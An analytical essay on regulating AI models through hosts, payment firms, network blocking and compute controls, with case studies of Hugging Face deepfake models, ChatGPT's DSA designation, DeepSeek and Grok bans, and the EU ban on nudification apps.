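The difficulty with tools appeared in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He used the model to run a chatbot that posted over 30,000 messages there, and he uploaded the model to Hugging Face. The company had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first proposed removing the easy-to-use online demo but keeping the model available for download with stronger warnings. Staff then decided to block access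 completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers who study hate speech might have had a use for it.

A host can judge a complaint about a photograph by looking at the photograph, but to judge a complaint about a model it has to run the model, and the result depends on the prompts it tries. Thousands of ordinary image generators can produce something illegal, so a repository cannot use that ability alone as its test for removal without removing them all. Some cases are still easy, such as a small add-on file trained to produce nude pictures of a named actress. The file has no plausible innocent purpose, and a repository can remove it much as it would remove a picture.

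### Hugging Face and Civitai

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators designed to depict identifiable people on Hugging Face and Civitai, a repository for image generators. About 96% of the variants targeted women, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Someone with a good home graphics card can make such a variant from about 20 photographs in 15 minutes. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) studied more than 230,000 models and 40 million images on Civitai and also found many models that imitated real people and a disproportionate rise in sexual content.

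Civitai banned AI models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes how easy they were to find there, although Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without consent.

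Hugging Face also runs models for its users through Spaces, small web applications that let anyone try a model in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested Spaces on behalf of AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms. They used a language model to read the code of the most popular Spaces in 14 categories. Only 3% showed signs of checking the images or videos they produced, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers then asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied with a single plain request.

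Finally, they set up image-editing Spaces of their own that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests:

sexual requests: 0.73 × 1,081 ≈ 790

of these, requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture: 0.83 × 790 ≈ 655

Women made up 95% of the people targeted, and 6.7% of the sexual requests concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved someone recognisable, so complaints from celebrities would cover very few of them.

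I doubt that the 73% figure is a minimum. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but an unfamiliar demo without visible restrictions may attract people whom better-known tools have refused. A week's traffic to a few Spaces is also weak evidence about Hugging Face as a whole. The finding about missing safeguards does not depend on this figure and is much firmer.

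*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content.

Hugging Face hosts 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, too many to test by hand. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and flags those that can produce intimate images of people without their consent. Testing suits models better than waiting for a notice because it checks what the tool can do. The DSA does not allow governments to impose general monitoring, but Hugging Face could adopt such a test voluntarily, and a regulator could ask for one where a specific law already bans the tool.

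### Why removal does not recall copies

A publicly downloadable model is a file that users can save and run on their own computers without contacting the repository again. Deleting the original prevents new downloads from that page, but users can keep using their copies, modify them or upload them elsewhere under another name.

The repository can block exact re-uploads by comparing hashes. But a user who changes one parameter slightly gets a new hash and a model that behaves the same. Other sites may not cooperate. The model marketplaces that Gorwa and Veale listed in 2023 included a peer-to-peer system with no content policy and no known home country.

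Removing a model still has some value because most people use what they can find easily. A model taken off a well-known site loses its search listing, instructions and one-click demo. Speed matters because removal cannot undo earlier downloads. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the DSA gives hosts no fixed deadline, whereas American and British rules now require platforms to remove AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours.

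A Space is different because the model runs on Hugging Face's hardware. If Hugging Face shuts the Space down, nobody can use it, including existing users. The company is therefore a compute provider as well as a host, and it has the same continuing control that a cloud company has over inference.

### ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, three and a half times the threshold for designation. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* explains that the Commission treats ChatGPT as a "hybrid service", a generative system that also searches the web, and that ChatGPT is the first AI assistant to receive such a designation. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, counts 28 designated services,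 which do not include Hugging Face or Civitai.

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. The company will have to:

- assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, mental health, fundamental rights and elections
- pay for yearly independent audits and set up a separate compliance department
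- publish a register of the advertisements it shows
- give approved researchers data for studying those risks

The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces, instead of a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content, for which hosts have legal protection. The search label, though, may not cover ordinary conversation. In Stan's example, the DSA should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a conversation about which of them to vote for, where misinformation may do more harm.

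Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest a way around this. The DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from the systems related to its search service, which arguably include the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine also think the assessment could cover how training data affect the information users receive. If the Commission agrees, auditors might examine OpenAI's data choices without showing that a particular work was in the training set, which would improve accountability.

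A chatbot inside a larger service can come under the DSA without being designated itself. The social network X has been a designated platform since 2023, and in January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding xAI's chatbot Grok.

### Ways to block a service

When an operator will not cooperate, a government can turn to the companies that connect it with its users.

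| Measure | Immediate effect | Usual way round it | Who else it may affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet providers stop looking up the domain name | Browsers cannot find the site | Another look-up service or a virtual private network (VPN) | Everyone who uses other pages on that domain |
| Internet providers block the network address | Connections fail | A VPN, or a new address for the site | Every other site at that address |
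| A registry takes the domain name away | The name fails worldwide | A new name | Users in countries where the service is legal |
| App stores remove the app | No new installations in that country | The website | People who need the app for lawful purposes |
| Payment companies withdraw | The site cannot accept cards | Cryptocurrency | Lawful sellers on the same site |

A VPN sends a user's traffic through another country. It costs little and takes minutes to install, so the measures in the first two rows mainly stop people who are not motivated enough to use one.

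Even after a website loses its domain name, search engines may still list its pages. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such deepfakes. For 26 members, the search results still included pages from domains that no longer existed. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove all results from a domain once authorities have seized it.

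Payment companies can act quickly and worldwide, which no single government can do. They forced Civitai to change a policy it had kept despite years of criticism. But they follow their own commercial judgement and don't have to give the public reasons or a way to appeal. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid all of its adult games from search, including lawful ones, after payment companies objected to some of the content.

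### DeepSeek and Grok

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek under the GDPR to stop processing Italians' data, and announced no end date. Two days earlier, it had asked DeepSeek what personal data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app had by then disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still reach its website, and anyone could download its models' parameters and run them elsewhere.

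South Korea got further by dealing with the company. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025 and resumed them on 28 April after changing its privacy terms. Existing users could keep using the app during the suspension. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner tried notice-and-takedown, reporting the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA. That left two American companies to judge whether DeepSeek's transfers of data to China were lawful, which a court would be better suited to decide.

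Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted against Grok in January 2026 after its users made large numbers of sexual images from photographs of real people. Indonesia restricted access on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, according to Fortune (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and considered their replies insufficient. Indonesia relied on a 2020 regulation that forbids online services from carrying prohibited content, and Malaysia relied on its communications law. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the authorities promised to restore access once the companies complied.

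They kept that promise quickly. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, after 12 days, when X confirmed that it had added safeguards, according to the regulator's statement in The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Indonesia followed on 1 February, after 22 days, and said it would keep checking X's measures.

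In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, despite the company's promises. Guides to evading the new restrictions were circulating openly. When a company says it has added safeguards, a regulator should test them before lifting a block and keep testing them afterwards.

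The cases suggest that blocking puts effective pressure on a company that wants to keep a market and expects to negotiate. It had much less effect on DeepSeek in Italy, where the company denied that the law applied to it.

### What older website blocking hit by mistake

Governments have blocked websites for more than twenty years, and they have repeatedly blocked the wrong ones. A 2002 Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block child abuse sites. In trying to block fewer than 400 sites, providers also cut off more than 1.1 million innocent ones, mostly because they shared network addresses with the targeted sites. A federal court struck down the law in 2004.

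Australia's financial regulator made the same mistake in 2013. It asked providers to block the network addresses of suspected fraud sites and later found that one request had affected about 250,000 other sites, though nearly all of them had little or no content. In December 2008 British providers blocked a Wikipedia page because of an album cover that the Internet Watch Foundation had put on its blocklist. Many people in Britain could not edit any Wikipedia page for several days, because the filter made a provider's customers appear to share one address, which Wikipedia had restricted.

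Network blocking still disrupts unrelated services. In October 2024 Italy's anti-piracy system briefly blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads. Cloudflare's many customers often share IP addresses, so blocking by address can now affect more unrelated sites than it could in 2002.

Because web traffic is encrypted, an internet provider can usually see which domain a customer visits but not which page. To block a single model on a repository such as Hugging Face, the provider would have to block the whole site, including millions of other models and nearly a million datasets. Only Hugging Face can remove a single model, so a complaint to the host is much better than blocking when the host is willing to act.

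Blocking can reduce lawbreaking when it covers many sites. Danaher and colleagues (2020) studied British court orders against piracy sites. After internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users moved to other piracy sites. When courts ordered blocks on 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, some users turned to legal services. A government should therefore expect little from blocking one nudification site. If it tries to block all of them, it must maintain a long list with few mistakes.

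### A ban on one use

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child abuse material, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that the ban applies both to systems designed for this purpose and to systems without reasonable safeguards against it. This avoids the problem with general tools, because a developer can keep offering an image generator if it takes reasonable steps to prevent abuse.

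Companies face fines of up to €35 million under the EU ban on AI nudification apps. The Commission has also begun asking Google, Apple and Meta what part their platforms play in bringing these apps to the public (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Apple's and Google's app stores are designated platforms under the DSA, so they must already assess the risks such apps pose.

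The ban had little visible effect on its first morning. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. Most relied on users ticking a box to confirm that the person had consented. None of ten sites tested with an AI-generated photograph rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. One day is too little time to judge the law fairly, but an operator could lose all its EU visitors and stay in business, because the EU accounted for only about a sixth of these sites' visits in October (6.3 million of 38 million).

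The sites use services from Cloudflare, Google and other mainstream companies. Existing law imposes fairly few duties on some of these suppliers, since a content delivery network counts as a cache. Shultz and colleagues propose that app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars be required to check whom they serve and be liable for failing to prevent abuse. This duty would resemble know-your-customer rules for compute providers but apply to far more customers, most of them harmless. It should therefore start with known offenders and high-traffic customers rather than require an identity check for everyone who buys a domain name.

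Compute providers would be of little help here. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Alibaba's Qwen, whose parameters are free to download, and rules based on a training threshold would not cover a business that has never trained a model.

### Milton Mueller's case against controlling compute

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *It's just distributed computing* (2025) that what people call AI is the latest product of a worldwide system of computers, networks, software and data. It depends on the same parts as everything else in that system, so in his view a regulator cannot isolate it as a separate technology.

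Processors that train a model can also simulate weather or render films, and data collected for one purpose can serve another. Mueller argues that a regulator governing AI as such would therefore have to supervise chips, software and data flows in general. No existing authority could do this across borders, and competing states are unlikely to create one. If they did, it would hold dangerous power over ordinary computing. Mueller concludes that governments should make rules for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, where they can identify the harm and the responsible party and often already have laws.

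The argument is convincing for most of the harms described above. A person with twenty photographs and a home graphics card can make a deepfake model, and only a rule about how the model is used can cover that person without policing everyone who owns such a card.

This argument is less convincing for the largest training runs, because so few companies have enough chips for them. A rule that covered only customers of that size would not affect ordinary computing. Rules on uses may also fail to prevent serious harm from a very capable model, because they apply only after someone has used it in a prohibited way, and the harm may come from a use that nobody had listed.

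But concentration at the frontier does not keep a given ability there. Suppose that a model with some dangerous skill takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that better methods keep halving the requirement every eight months. Four years bring six halvings:

10^26 ÷ 2^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

About 760 H100s, the size of cluster at which the American export rule begins to apply, could do that in two months. A regulator that wanted to keep controlling the same ability would have to lower its threshold every year and would eventually supervise thousands of clusters, much as Mueller fears. A high threshold therefore gives a government time to prepare, by finding out what new models can do before many people have them, but it cannot contain an ability permanently.

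### How states build around control points

Governments can use infrastructure as a source of power without a central world authority. In *Infrastructural power*, Ortiz Freuler (2025) observes that they have been shifting their attention from international forums and standards bodies such as the IETF to physical parts of the network. He defines "points of control" as places where someone can restrict or shape the flow of information, and distinguishes six strategies that states use towards them. A state can build a route around such a point, add a layer of rules and software that neutralises it, break it up, spread its governance among more parties, take it over, or create smaller local alternatives.

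Brazil chose to bypass a control point after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence was intercepting traffic at cable stations in the United States. Most Brazilian data bound for Europe passed through those stations, and the only direct cable was old and slow. With EU support, Brazil sped up work on EllaLink, a new cable to Europe with many times the capacity. Brazil then depended less on the American stations, which continued to operate.

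China has created local alternatives in AI. It blocked Hugging Face in 2023, and Chinese developers now share models through domestic repositories such as Alibaba's ModelScope. It also buys Huawei's chips in place of those it cannot get under American export rules. Ramzanali proposes structurally separating clouds from AI developers in the United States, which would break up a control point.

Ortiz Freuler thinks these strategies could help weaker countries resist coercion by powerful governments and companies. That aim is reasonable, but it complicates using compute providers for safety. Every time the United States withholds chips for its own advantage, other countries have more reason to pay for a supply that it cannot cut off. A country with such a supply could also ignore a justified order against a dangerous developer. A government that wants to keep its control over compute would do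 better to use it rarely, for purposes that other governments share, and to give them a say in the rules.
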